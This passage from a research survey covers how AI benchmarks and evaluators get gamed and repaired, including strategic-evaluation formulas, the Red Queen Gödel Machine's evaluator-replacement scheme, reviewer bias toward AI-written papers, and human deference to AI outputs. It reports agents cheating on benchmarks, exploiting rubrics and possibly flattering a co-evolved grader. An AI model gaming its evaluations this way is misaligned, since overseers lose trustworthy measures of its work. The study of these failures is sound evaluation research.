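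Before releasing a benchmark, makers can have agents try to cheat on it, as Mohl and colleagues suggested. They can also train a small model on items like their own and examine what it does, as shash42 advises. Such checks might have revealed that the best strategy on PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve small models, is to copy the reasoning of a stronger model. That strategy would not help a laboratory whose model is already the strongest. Gal adds that different people should design and attack a safety metric, because the two jobs reward opposite results.

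Asking the agent being optimised to look for its own shortcuts is less reliable. In the graphics-processor study, having agents review their own history for signs of exploitation cut the rate of false gains from 78.5% to 59.1% in the best setting. The same setting raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second benchmark.

### Leakage and variance in strategic evaluation

*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, uses game theory to work out how much of a test an evaluator should reveal. In the game, society needs AI to do many tasks, some more often than others, and the evaluator knows only some of them. The developer may know more, and builds whichever model it expects to score best.

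If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on any others. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer has to prepare for everything that might be on it, perhaps including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4*B* × *TV*

where *B* is the largest difference in score that two models could have on one task. *TV* is the distance between what the developer expects on the test and what society needs, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

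A score from a single task is very noisy. Drawing *k* tasks in each round reduces its variance to about *σ*²/*k*, where *σ*² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. But it also shows the developer *k* tasks per round, and the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. If the developer starts with an accurate view of society's needs, the limit on the loss after *t* rounds is

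4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

where *N* is the total number of tasks that matter. With 1,000 tasks, the fraction after 20 rounds is 0.17 if the evaluator draws 10 tasks a round and 0.50 if it draws 50. Drawing 50 reduces the variance to a fifth and makes the limit on the loss three times as high.

Rotating the tasks doesn't solve this if they keep coming from the same biased list, because the developer learns the bias. The evaluator also has to correct the list, using incident reports, audits and complaints to find what it lacks. Let *ρ* be the share of the test that the evaluator corrects in each round. A rule of thumb for the best number of tasks is

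*k* = *σρN* / (√(*ρN*) − *σ*)

as long as *ρN* is larger than *σ*². With 1,000 tasks, a *σ* of 0.3 and a correction rate of 10%, the evaluator should draw about three tasks per round. With a rate of 40% it could draw about six, because what the developer learns goes out of date sooner. A task here can be a whole dataset, so three is less tiny than it sounds. The formula also gives equal weight to the variance and the loss to society. A regulator deciding whether to ban a product might care more about a precise score, and would then want more tasks.

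Truong and colleagues simulated the game with tasks based on 48 models' answers to the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With correction rates of 10% or 20%, the loss rose at first and then declined. The simulated developers always chose the model with the best expected score, whereas real developers also have customers and deadlines to consider. Real evaluators may also be slower than the simulated one. The paper notes that HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

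### Whether better tests can remove the problem

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that better tests can reduce gaming but never eliminate it. Evaluators work under the same competitive pressures as the companies they evaluate, and developers optimise for every successful benchmark. A replacement benchmark helps only until developers and models adapt to it as well. The essay therefore treats the loss of accuracy as a permanent feature of measuring AI, because repairing individual tests does not remove the cause.

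They propose that oversight bodies regularly check whether their metrics still measure what they should. Each major evaluation would expire on a set date unless someone revalidated it. Evaluators would report several measures separately instead of merging them into one score, and would study how each metric failed before replacing it. A sudden jump in scores with no improvement for users, for example, would be a reason to investigate the test.

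The essay overstates how directly models adapt to benchmarks. It describes benchmarks as inputs to the reward that a model learns from, with no human in between. That was true of the rubric experiments, but a hidden benchmark affects training only if a developer uses its scores to make decisions. Developers can avoid using the scores this way, and auditors can check whether they do.

*Strategic Evaluation* gives a stronger reply. In its model, continual correction reduces the loss to a small remainder, even though the developer keeps adapting. Gaming never disappears, but it need not get worse. The rubric experiments offer some support, since the share of new credits that were wrong held steady under the stronger judge, though it rose under the weaker one. A small, stable error is good enough for many purposes.

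However, the reply depends on information from outside the test. In the model, the evaluator finds gaps in proportion to how badly the test neglects them, as it might if every neglected user complained. But real complaints come mostly from people who notice a failure and know where to report it. A patient who follows a confident but wrong answer about a dose may never learn that it was wrong, so the evaluator would have to look for such cases, for example by having doctors review a random sample of real conversations.

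## Replacing the evaluator as the system improves

People who correct a test by hand can improve it only as fast as they find its faults. Several research groups have therefore begun to improve evaluators automatically, using the same search that improves the agents. The most fully documented attempt is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues at Cambridge, NVIDIA and other institutions presented in a June 2026 paper of the same name and extended in October. During a run, a better evaluator can replace the current one only after a check against an anchor.

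### Why a fixed test stalls a self-improving agent

A self-improving agent edits its own code, tests the new versions and keeps those that do well. The language model inside it usually stays the same, while its instructions, tools and surrounding program change. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this for coding agents and keeps successful versions in an archive, so that later edits can build on any of them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other work, such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and lets the agent rewrite the part of itself that proposes edits. In both systems, the tasks and scoring stay fixed for the whole run.

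Such a search stalls once its fixed test is saturated. In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues kept the same paper reviewer throughout, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so no further edit could raise the score. A reviewer that is too harsh can also stall the search. A fixed reviewing prompt from the company Sakana AI accepted only 1 of 100 papers from the writer it had guided, so nearly every version of that writer must have scored equally badly.

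Letting the reviewer change freely would be worse, because a more lenient reviewer could raise the writer's score even if the writing hadn't improved. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is an attempt to let the standard change while keeping track of what counts as improvement. It is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

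### How an evaluator gets replaced

Each candidate in the search is a workspace that holds the code for several roles, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer.

1. The program freezes one reviewer for a stretch of the search called an epoch. That reviewer accepts or rejects the papers of every writer tested in the epoch, so all of them face the same standard.
2. An editing agent changes the code of promising workspaces, which produces new writers and also new reviewers. The program judges a workspace partly by how well its descendants do, since some edits pay off only later.
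3. The program tests the new reviewers, called challengers, on the anchor. For papers, the anchor is a set of human decisions to accept or reject research papers.
4. At a checkpoint, the program compares the frozen reviewer with the challengers and freezes the one with the best anchor score for the next epoch. The current reviewer wins ties.
5. If a challenger wins, the program erases every score that the old reviewer gave.

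The editing agent sees results on training examples but never the validation results that decide which versions survive.

#### The lower bound

The anchor score is a cautious estimate of accuracy. If a reviewer has judged *S* anchor papers correctly and *F* incorrectly, its score is the 5% quantile of the distribution

Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*)

This distribution shows how likely each possible value of the reviewer's true accuracy is, given the results and assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. There is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is above the score.

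Suppose the current reviewer has judged 80 of 100 anchor papers correctly, and a challenger has judged 9 of 10 correctly. The challenger is more accurate, at 90% against 80%, but its score is lower, at 0.636 against 0.725, so the program does not promote it. If the challenger went on to judge 90 of 100 correctly, its score would be about 0.84 and it would replace the current reviewer.

The replacement rule protects against small samples, but it does not test whether the difference between two reviewers is real. It is therefore weaker than Iacob and colleagues suggest in a plainer account of the method, where they write that a challenger wins only when they are "fairly sure it is statistically better". With 100 papers each, a challenger with 81 correct answers would replace a reviewer with 80. A challenger that judged only ten papers and got them all right would also replace that reviewer,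 with a score of 0.762 under the rule. A reviewer whose true accuracy is 80% has an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten, and a long search tests many reviewers.

#### Erasure and checkpoints

The program has to erase a replaced reviewer's scores because they reflect a different standard. If a lenient reviewer accepted 90% of one writer's papers and its strict successor accepts 50% of another's, the first writer looks better whether or not it is. The program erases only scores that depended on the replaced reviewer, so it keeps results from running code, for example. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of candidates after a replacement correlated at 0.90 or higher with the ranking before it, so the new reviewer hardly affected the search. When the program erased the scores, the ranking changed substantially and did not drift back, although the best line of descent survived.

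When records are erased, the program has to test old candidates again if the search returns to them. To limit this retesting, the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations, and keep doubling. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the last checkpoint falls at 8,192, and replacing the reviewer at every checkpoint could erase at most 16,383 records in total. If the program could replace the reviewer after every evaluation, the total could reach about 75 million. The schedule also leaves the final third of the run to the last reviewer, which should be the best.

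#### Comparing scores across epochs

Erasure keeps the ranking consistent but does not show whether the agents improved from one epoch to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends rescoring saved versions of a system with different versions of the evaluator. For example, a writer's acceptance rate might fall from 80% to 50% after the reviewer is replaced and the writer is edited further. If the new reviewer accepts 35% of the old writer's saved papers, the stricter standard lowered the rate by 45 percentage points and the writer's improvement raised it by 15.

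Iacob and colleagues handle this by choosing the best writer of each epoch and then having a fixed panel of reviewers score its papers.

### Coding: a small gain and an uninformative reviewer

Programs already check the answers in Polyglot, a coding benchmark, so it doesn't strictly need a learned reviewer. Iacob and colleagues still added one, with accepted and rejected code changes as its anchor. Querying a reviewer once takes much less compute than running an agent on a task over many turns. Their baseline, HGM-H, combines *Hyperagents* with a more efficient search method and keeps its evaluators fixed.

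The Red Queen system solved 71.7% of the 166 held-out tasks and the baseline solved 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. Red Queen used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, but that count stops when the run's best agent first reaches its highest score. The total budgets were the same, and a developer who doesn't yet know which agent will turn out best would have to keep searching past that point. Each method had only one run, so the saving might not appear in another.

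The October version adds a test on DeepSWE, using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort as the underlying model. The Red Queen system solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, and the baseline solved 21. This time the Red Queen system used more tokens than the baseline to find its best agent, 587 million against 429 million.

The new data can also be used to check the reviewers, since every code change they judged also had a test result. By the time the search produced its best coding agent, it had replaced the reviewer three times, and each replacement accepted at least 93% of the code changes that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Yet the reviewer's score on the anchor had risen at each replacement. The first rise came from more evidence about a reviewer of the same basic design, so the score, which is a lower bound, can rise simply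 because a reviewer has been tested on more of the anchor.

Only the last reviewer could tell good changes from bad, and it did so poorly, accepting 35.0% of passing changes and 20.8% of failing ones. If there was a gain on DeepSWE, the reviewers' verdicts probably did not produce it. Shared code is a more likely cause, because 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts that both the coder and the reviewer used, or changed both roles. An instruction that makes a reviewer trace a bug more carefully may also help a coder do so.

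### Papers: higher acceptance by model reviewers

The largest gains came in paper writing, where the writer produces a full paper from the title and abstract of a human-written one. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four reviewers judged all of them. The table shows the percentages accepted.

| Writer | Sakana prompt | *Hyperagents* reviewer | Baseline reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
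| Baseline | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen, similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen, longer search | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

The last column amounts to gains of 1.78 and 1.86 times over the baseline. The longer search used about five times as many tokens as the shorter one and scored 1.7 points higher, a difference well within the margin of error.

One of the four reviewers came out of the same search as the winning writers, so those writers might have learned to please it. Without that reviewer, the means are 25.7, 42.0 and 43.7, and the Red Queen writers still lead by factors of 1.64 and 1.70. A second problem is harder to remove. Iacob and colleagues call the panel diverse, but all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, with different instructions and surrounding code, and GPT-5.5 also wrote the papers. Any bias specific to that model is likely to affect all four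 reviewers' judgments.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that no person rated the papers and that the panel measures what reviewers accept, not scientific merit. The result therefore shows that the writers became better at satisfying reviewers built on one model, including some they had not encountered during the search, but not that a scientist would prefer the papers.

A human reader might well object to things these reviewers missed. The starting version of the writer was a single model call that couldn't run experiments, so it would have had to invent any results beyond those in the abstract. Some of the edits that produced the best writer also dealt with form, such as setting a longer word target and continuing a paper from the exact point where the output had stopped. A complete paper is better than a truncated one, but edits like these don't improve the science.

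The choice of baseline also matters because the baseline writer had learned from the Sakana prompt, which rejected almost everything. Its weak performance shows that an overly harsh reviewer is a bad guide, and the earlier experiment with 75 accepted papers shows the same for an overly lenient one. Neither result shows how well a writer would do under a well-chosen, fixed reviewer. Rerunning the search with its own final reviewer in place from the start would separate the benefit of replacing reviewers from the benefit of having a good one.

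Having people check AI-written papers is feasible. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference where human experts reviewed 79 submissions without seeing the model reviewers' verdicts. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.09. The organisers also used an automatic check of the references to estimate that only about 44% of submissions had no invented ones. A reviewer that judges how plausible a paper sounds could easily miss invented references.

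### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

The baseline reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written papers in the test set and between 64% and 86% of the AI-written papers in the table, so its acceptance rate was 1.42 to 1.91 times as high for AI-written papers.

Iacob and colleagues corrected this at an epoch boundary. When a new reviewer took over, the program collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. During the next epoch, reviewers earned credit for rejecting these papers as well as for agreeing with the human decisions in the anchor. A reviewer that rejected everything would have scored badly on the anchor, so the search had to find a stricter one that was not indiscriminate. The selected reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of those by the two Red Queen writers.

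The correction also made the reviewer harsher on human papers, though less so than on AI papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the previous version and 88% for the baseline reviewer. Half of the 100 human papers in the test had originally been accepted, so these figures imply that the corrected reviewer rejected about 19 of those 50, compared with about 12 for the previous version.

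Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human ones on average, which nobody measured. If they were much worse, a reviewer that accepted both at the same rate would still be too lenient towards AI. The correction also treats each of the old reviewer's acceptances of AI-written papers as a mistake, so a reviewer would lose credit for accepting a good one.

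Other research supports the suspicion that model reviewers favour AI-written papers, although not uniformly. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three model reviewers compared human papers with matched papers by language models. The human papers won only 19% of the comparisons when GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the reviewer. Two people also judged each of the 15 pairs on which the models favoured the AI version most. They chose the human paper in 17 of 30 verdicts (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. But even if the human judges had no preference, they would still disagree with the models, which preferred the AI version in all 15 pairs. Because these were the most extreme cases, they are weak evidence about a typical pair.

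*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study of scientific abstracts in which accept decisions did not depend on whether AI had generated the text. It also cites evidence that human reviewers give weak papers, but not strong ones, lower scores when they contain detectable AI text. Model judges preferred answers labelled as human-written. Anyone who collects human verdicts on AI-written papers to get a better anchor should therefore hide who wrote each paper, or the anchor may contain the opposite bias.

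### Proofs: a prover and its own grader

For mathematics, the search produced a prover that writes Olympiad proofs and a grader that marks them out of 7. The anchor was a set of proofs that people had marked. Grading proofs is easier than reviewing papers because the grader can compare each proof with a reference solution.

Three model graders marked every prover's answers to 20 problems. At a similar stage of the search, the Red Queen prover only equalled the baseline, with a mean score of 3.73. After a longer search it reached 4.33, above the 4.07 of a hand-built prover for Olympiad problems. But one of the three graders had developed alongside the Red Queen prover. On the other two graders' marks, the Red Queen prover scored 4.03, the hand-built prover 4.08 and the baseline 3.60.

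The disagreement is plainest in the number of proofs that received full marks.

| Prover | ProofAutoGrader | Baseline grader | Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Baseline | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Red Queen, longer search | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

All three graders gave the same totals for the first two provers. The Red Queen grader gave more full marks than the others only to its own partner, and this moved that prover from last or joint last place to first. The prover may have learned to exploit its grader's weaknesses, as models do when they train against a rubric. Alternatively, the grader may have recognised good proofs that the others missed, since it agreed best with human marks on the anchor and was instructed to credit valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. No person marked the proofs, though a mathematician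 could settle the question by marking 20.

A further experiment with a cheaper model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gives some support to replacing the grader. Provers averaged 3.60 with the full method and 2.64 when the grader never changed, but the 95% intervals (2.55 to 4.67 and 1.74 to 3.55) overlap considerably.

### What the anchor prevents and what it rules out

The anchor stops the reviewer and the writer from drifting together towards a standard that favours them both. A reviewer that began to accept everything would misjudge half of the human papers and be replaced. But the anchor also limits how far the reviewer can improve. Iacob and colleagues concede that it confines evaluators to "the anchor's own decision boundary".

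For papers, that boundary is the line between accepted and rejected, so the anchor contains no information about which of two accepted papers is better. Once several reviewers get nearly all the anchor papers right, their scores no longer show which reviewer is best, and a tie leaves the current reviewer in place. The system is then back to a fixed test, with a ceiling that is higher than before but still set by the anchor.

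Errors in the anchor also carry over. Conferences reject some good papers and accept some bad ones, and a reviewer can raise its score by learning their habits. If the human reviewers undervalued careful replications, the best-scoring challenger would probably undervalue them too, and the writers would learn to avoid them. Iacob and colleagues mention that both the paper decisions and the proof marks are imperfect, and hope to make later versions depend less on good anchors.

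Other systems that revise their evaluators face the same choice, and most keep an outside check. According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), earlier methods validate an improved evaluator against a benchmark, a formal verifier, trusted answers or human judgement. One system it describes lets agents change their own benchmark while Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, stays fixed. *VeriEvolve* itself writes a checker from a task's instructions and starting state, then revises it using agents' results. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes similar work on systems that handle images. JarvisEvo calibrates its judge of image edits against human scores before using it for training, while MagicGUI-RMS retrains its judge on cases where it disagrees with a general-purpose evaluator. Retraining this way takes less human effort, but the judge may pick up the other evaluator's mistakes.

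Games avoid the problem because, unlike papers and medical advice, they have rules that determine who wins. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. The opponents keep changing, so the test gets harder, but nobody has to judge whether a program has won.

#### An anchor of ten examples

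Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, used an anchor of only ten trusted examples. They built a metric from many small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. A search adds, revises and removes detectors so that the metric agrees with the ten examples and with the consensus about a larger number of unlabelled outputs. A second set of trusted examples, withheld from the search, serves as an audit. At the same time, another search uses the metric to improve an agent's skills.

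Zhang and colleagues tested this method on writing code, querying company databases and writing reports. It achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill search produced with trusted answers or the best available rubric. When they removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector with no useful content.

However, the anchor did not prevent gaming. An independent judge found that the agent had learned report-writing skills that exploited the rubric. Adding one detector fixed this, and a judge that took the task into account then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. Ten examples were apparently enough to keep the metric measuring roughly the right thing, but not to close every loophole. Under the Red Queen rule, even an evaluator that got all ten right would have a lower bound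 of only 0.76. One advantage of a metric made of separate detectors is that a person can read it and see what is missing.

Some newer work aims to do without an outside check. *Verify by Doing* (2026), for example, sets out to develop an agent and its evaluation together without external feedback. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw is a reason to look closely at what keeps the evaluation reliable in such a system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that every self-improvement loop relies on some signal in place of human judgement, and that the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can improve the system.

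### Adding objectives and keeping the anchor as a guardrail

Iacob and colleagues propose adding objectives to overcome the anchor's limit. The anchor would keep the evaluator from straying, while the other objectives would move it towards distinctions that the anchor does not contain. Their first example is the correction for AI-written papers, since the human decisions in the anchor did not indicate how to treat a paper written by a machine.

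In that case the researchers chose the objective. They decided that accepting AI-written papers more readily was a fault, that the fix was to reward rejections, and that some loss of accuracy on human papers was tolerable. They also chose the anchor and the promotion rule. The editing agent can rewrite the instructions and tools of every role, including its own, but not the scoring or the rule for replacing evaluators. They write that making those editable would require much stronger guardrails than the ones they tested.

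Adding an objective also means choosing a weight for it. In an earlier version of the method, the anchor alone determined which reviewer took over. In the October version, a reviewer tested on a collection of AI-written papers is scored by a weighted average of three lower bounds, one each for accepted human papers, rejected human papers, and the AI-written papers, which it is supposed to reject.

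| Reviewer | Accepted human papers | Rejected human papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, A averages 0.60 and B 0.75, so B replaces A. If the AI-written papers count for 10% and the other two groups for 45% each, A scores higher, 0.740 to 0.733. The anchor cannot determine which weights are right, for the same reason that test results could not determine how much a buyer should value maintainable code.

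A guardrail can rule out objectives that make a reviewer contradict the human decisions, but many objectives would pass. One might reward papers whose results other laboratories could easily reproduce, and another might reward papers that surprise experts. Both could leave accuracy on the anchor at 80% and still produce very different writers. Iacob and colleagues hope for systems in which agents and evaluators improve one another "without further human intervention". If a model in such a system also proposed the objectives, whatever chose among those that fit the anchor equally well would be setting the system's goal.

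The people affected may also want a say in how far the guardrail can be relaxed. A conference swamped with machine-written submissions might gladly use the corrected reviewer. But that reviewer turns down seven extra good papers in every 50, and the people who wrote them would probably want a different weight.

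## Where people keep control, and how much checking that takes

In the Red Queen experiments, people chose the anchor and the objectives, but nobody rated the papers the search produced. Other semi-automated systems also involve people at only a few points and leave the rest to models. The table lists six points where a person can step in.

| Point of control | What a person can catch | What can still get through |
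|---|---|---|
| Writing the target | An ability nobody needs to measure; a vague or contested term | A clear definition that a model turns into a different test |
| Limiting topics | Trivial or irrelevant topics | Important topics that nobody proposed; bad questions on good topics |
| Reading sample items | Wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, items that miss their description | Rare faults, faults the reader also misses, a wrong target |
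| Labelling the anchor | A judge whose standard differs from people's | Mistakes the labellers share; cases the anchor leaves out |
| Approving a new evaluator | An evaluator that fails on known good or bad work | Errors on kinds of work that the approval test leaves out |
| Retiring a benchmark | Saturation, leaked items, faults beyond repair | A test that still separates models but no longer matters |

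### Writing the target and limiting topics

One way to write a target is to start from an important question. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes the question of whether AI can get better at a task by attempting it repeatedly. If it can, tests before release can't show the limits of what a system will later do. Epoch therefore built EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a long strategic board game. Models have so far shown little or no improvement with practice. Starting from the question makes the target easier to criticise, because a reader can ask whether a board game is a good enough example of learning in general.

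People can limit topics with a rule, such as AutoBencher's page-view threshold, or by choosing from a list. Tom Adamczewski chooses from a list for MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI rebuilds existing programs without seeing their source code. In the podcast interview, he told Epoch AI that models don't have great taste in programs to include, but their knowledge of computing is so broad that he can keep asking for ideas and pick the good ones. This removes poor suggestions with little effort, but it doesn't recover good topics that the model never suggests. GPT-4 favored famous topics in AutoBencher, which suggests that such omissions can follow a pattern. Writing a short list of topics before looking at the model's list would help to expose these omissions.

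### Criteria drift

Even people who know what they want may be unable to write it down before they see some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, then writes several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

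Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs if most of the entries were proper nouns. One of them also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to stay consistent with their earlier grades, not because they thought the output was bad.

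People could also agree on the words of a criterion and mean different things. All the participants had a rule against hashtags. One thought "#Nike" in a tweet should produce no entry for Nike, while another wanted the entry without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked only for the "#" character, so it matched one person's grades but not the other's.

Drift is not always an improvement. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model did. The study doesn't show which. Someone revising a rule could check whether it still seems right when applied to answers from people or a different model.

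The study had only nine participants, working mainly on one task, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is. Their criteria might also have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this to courts, where standards keep developing as new cases come in. Judging at the International Mathematical Olympiad gives their view some support. Greg Burnham told Epoch AI that the judges start with extensive rubrics and a process refined over decades, yet still revise the rubrics during scoring as new things come up.

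People cannot fully write a target in advance, because a definition covers only the cases its writer imagined, and a new model will produce others. They need to grade some real answers before they settle a rubric, and to revisit their earlier grades when they change the rubric. One participant in the EvalGen study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Revising a standard makes old and new scores hard to compare. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to handle this. The researchers used one round of human ratings to tune a system that generates research ideas, then tested whether its new ideas still rated higher in a second round. They used control ideas to measure how far the raters' standards had moved between rounds. Suppose the control ideas average 6.0 in the first round and 5.5 in the second. If standards moved equally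 for all ideas, new ideas that average 5.8 in the second round would have averaged 6.3 in the first.

A revised criterion also has to change the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts. Anyone who rewrites a criterion should rerun the judge on old answers and check whether the right verdicts change.

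### How many items to read

Suppose a share *p* of a benchmark's items is flawed. The chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a reader finds no flaws in *n* random items, the flaw rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 150 clean items, the limit is about 2%, so a benchmark of 2,000 items could still contain up to about 40 flawed ones.

Estimating a flaw rate takes more reading than ruling out a high one. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, a reader needs about

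*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

items. If the true rate is about 5% and the margin is 2 points, *n* is about 456. Halving the margin to 1 point raises it to about 1,825. BenchBench's audit of 146 items, in which at least one auditor found a fatal flaw in five, is consistent with rates from about 1% to 8%.

These numbers barely depend on the size of the benchmark unless the sample is a large part of it, so auditing 456 items is a small job for a test with 20,000. The makers of a 100-task benchmark can read every task.

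Checking a sample of items gives a reliable flaw rate for the whole test only if the sample is random. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can spot flaws planted in machine learning research, concentrated its human checks on items that the strongest models had failed, so its sample can't give that rate. Its approach is still a sensible way to find bad items. Among the reviewed items that at least two of the three top models solved, 82 of 88 (93%) were valid.

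Checks on a judge need similar care. Bloom's judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. The usual way to find the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *z* is 1.29 and its standard error is 0.16. Converting the ends of the interval back gives a range of roughly 0.75 to 0.92, or slightly wider because this is a rank correlation. About 150 transcripts would halve the width of the range.

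#### A wrong target

A random audit of items cannot detect a wrong target. The reader counts an item as flawed only if it doesn't match the stated target. If every item matches a badly chosen target, *p* is zero and the reader finds no flaws, whether the sample has 150 items or 15,000.

Suppose a hospital wants a test of first-aid advice, and the written target mentions only adults. All the items could be clear, correct and on topic, and the test would still leave out how to help a choking infant. Reading more items would make the hospital more confident in the test without revealing the gap.

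The hospital would have a much better chance if it sampled the questions people actually ask. If 10% of them concern children, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one, and someone reading the sample could then notice that the benchmark has no such questions. Real questions can show that a subject is missing, but not how much weight the benchmark should give it.

### Whether reviewers catch errors or defer to the model

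The audit arithmetic also depends on the reader recognising every flaw. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. The study used only ten tables, so each rate is based on very few examples, but the difference is large.

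If a reader who catches a share *c* of flaws finds none in a sample of *n* items, they can rule out flaw rates above about 3/(*cn*). After finding no flaws in 150 items, a reader who catches 82% of flaws can rule out rates above about 2.4%, while one who catches 31% can rule out only rates above about 6%. The second reader would need to find no flaws in about 480 items to rule out rates above 2%. The share caught is likely to be lowest on the items that most need checking, such as hard questions with subtly wrong answer keys.

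Workers who were sceptical of AI did better because they let fewer errors through. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. When workers had to supply the right figure for every error they reported, they reported fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms, so accuracy barely changed. Benchmark makers who want readers to report doubts should probably not ask them to correct each item too.

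#### Explanations and evidence

What reviewers see alongside an answer affects how much they defer to it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third a model's explanation of why the answer was right. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

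| Supporting material | Seconds per judgement | Answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 41% |

With the explanations, people worked faster but missed most of the errors. Their overall accuracy was still 80.8%, compared with 85.7% with the full article, because most answers were right and accepting nearly all of them gave a high score. The comparison puts explanations at a disadvantage, since the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. A model asked to argue both sides might mislead people less. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people tended to do better with the full text than with the short extracts, although the difference was not statistically significant.

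Experts also defer to AI, though less dramatically. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Their estimates improved overall with the AI, but they abandoned initially correct judgements for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

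Replacing human reviewers with models doesn't solve the problem. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined benchmarks that test grammar with pairs of sentences, one of which is labeled as the acceptable one. Human judges considered 5.5% of the pairs in BLiMP, an English benchmark of this kind, to be bad. A panel of three models flagged 1.7% of the pairs and caught about 11% of the bad ones. The panel still agreed with the human verdicts on 94.9% of pairs, but a validator that approved everything would have agreed on 94.5%. When most items are sound, high agreement is weak evidence that a validator catches the bad ones, as with BenchBench's two auditors.

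### Labelling the anchor

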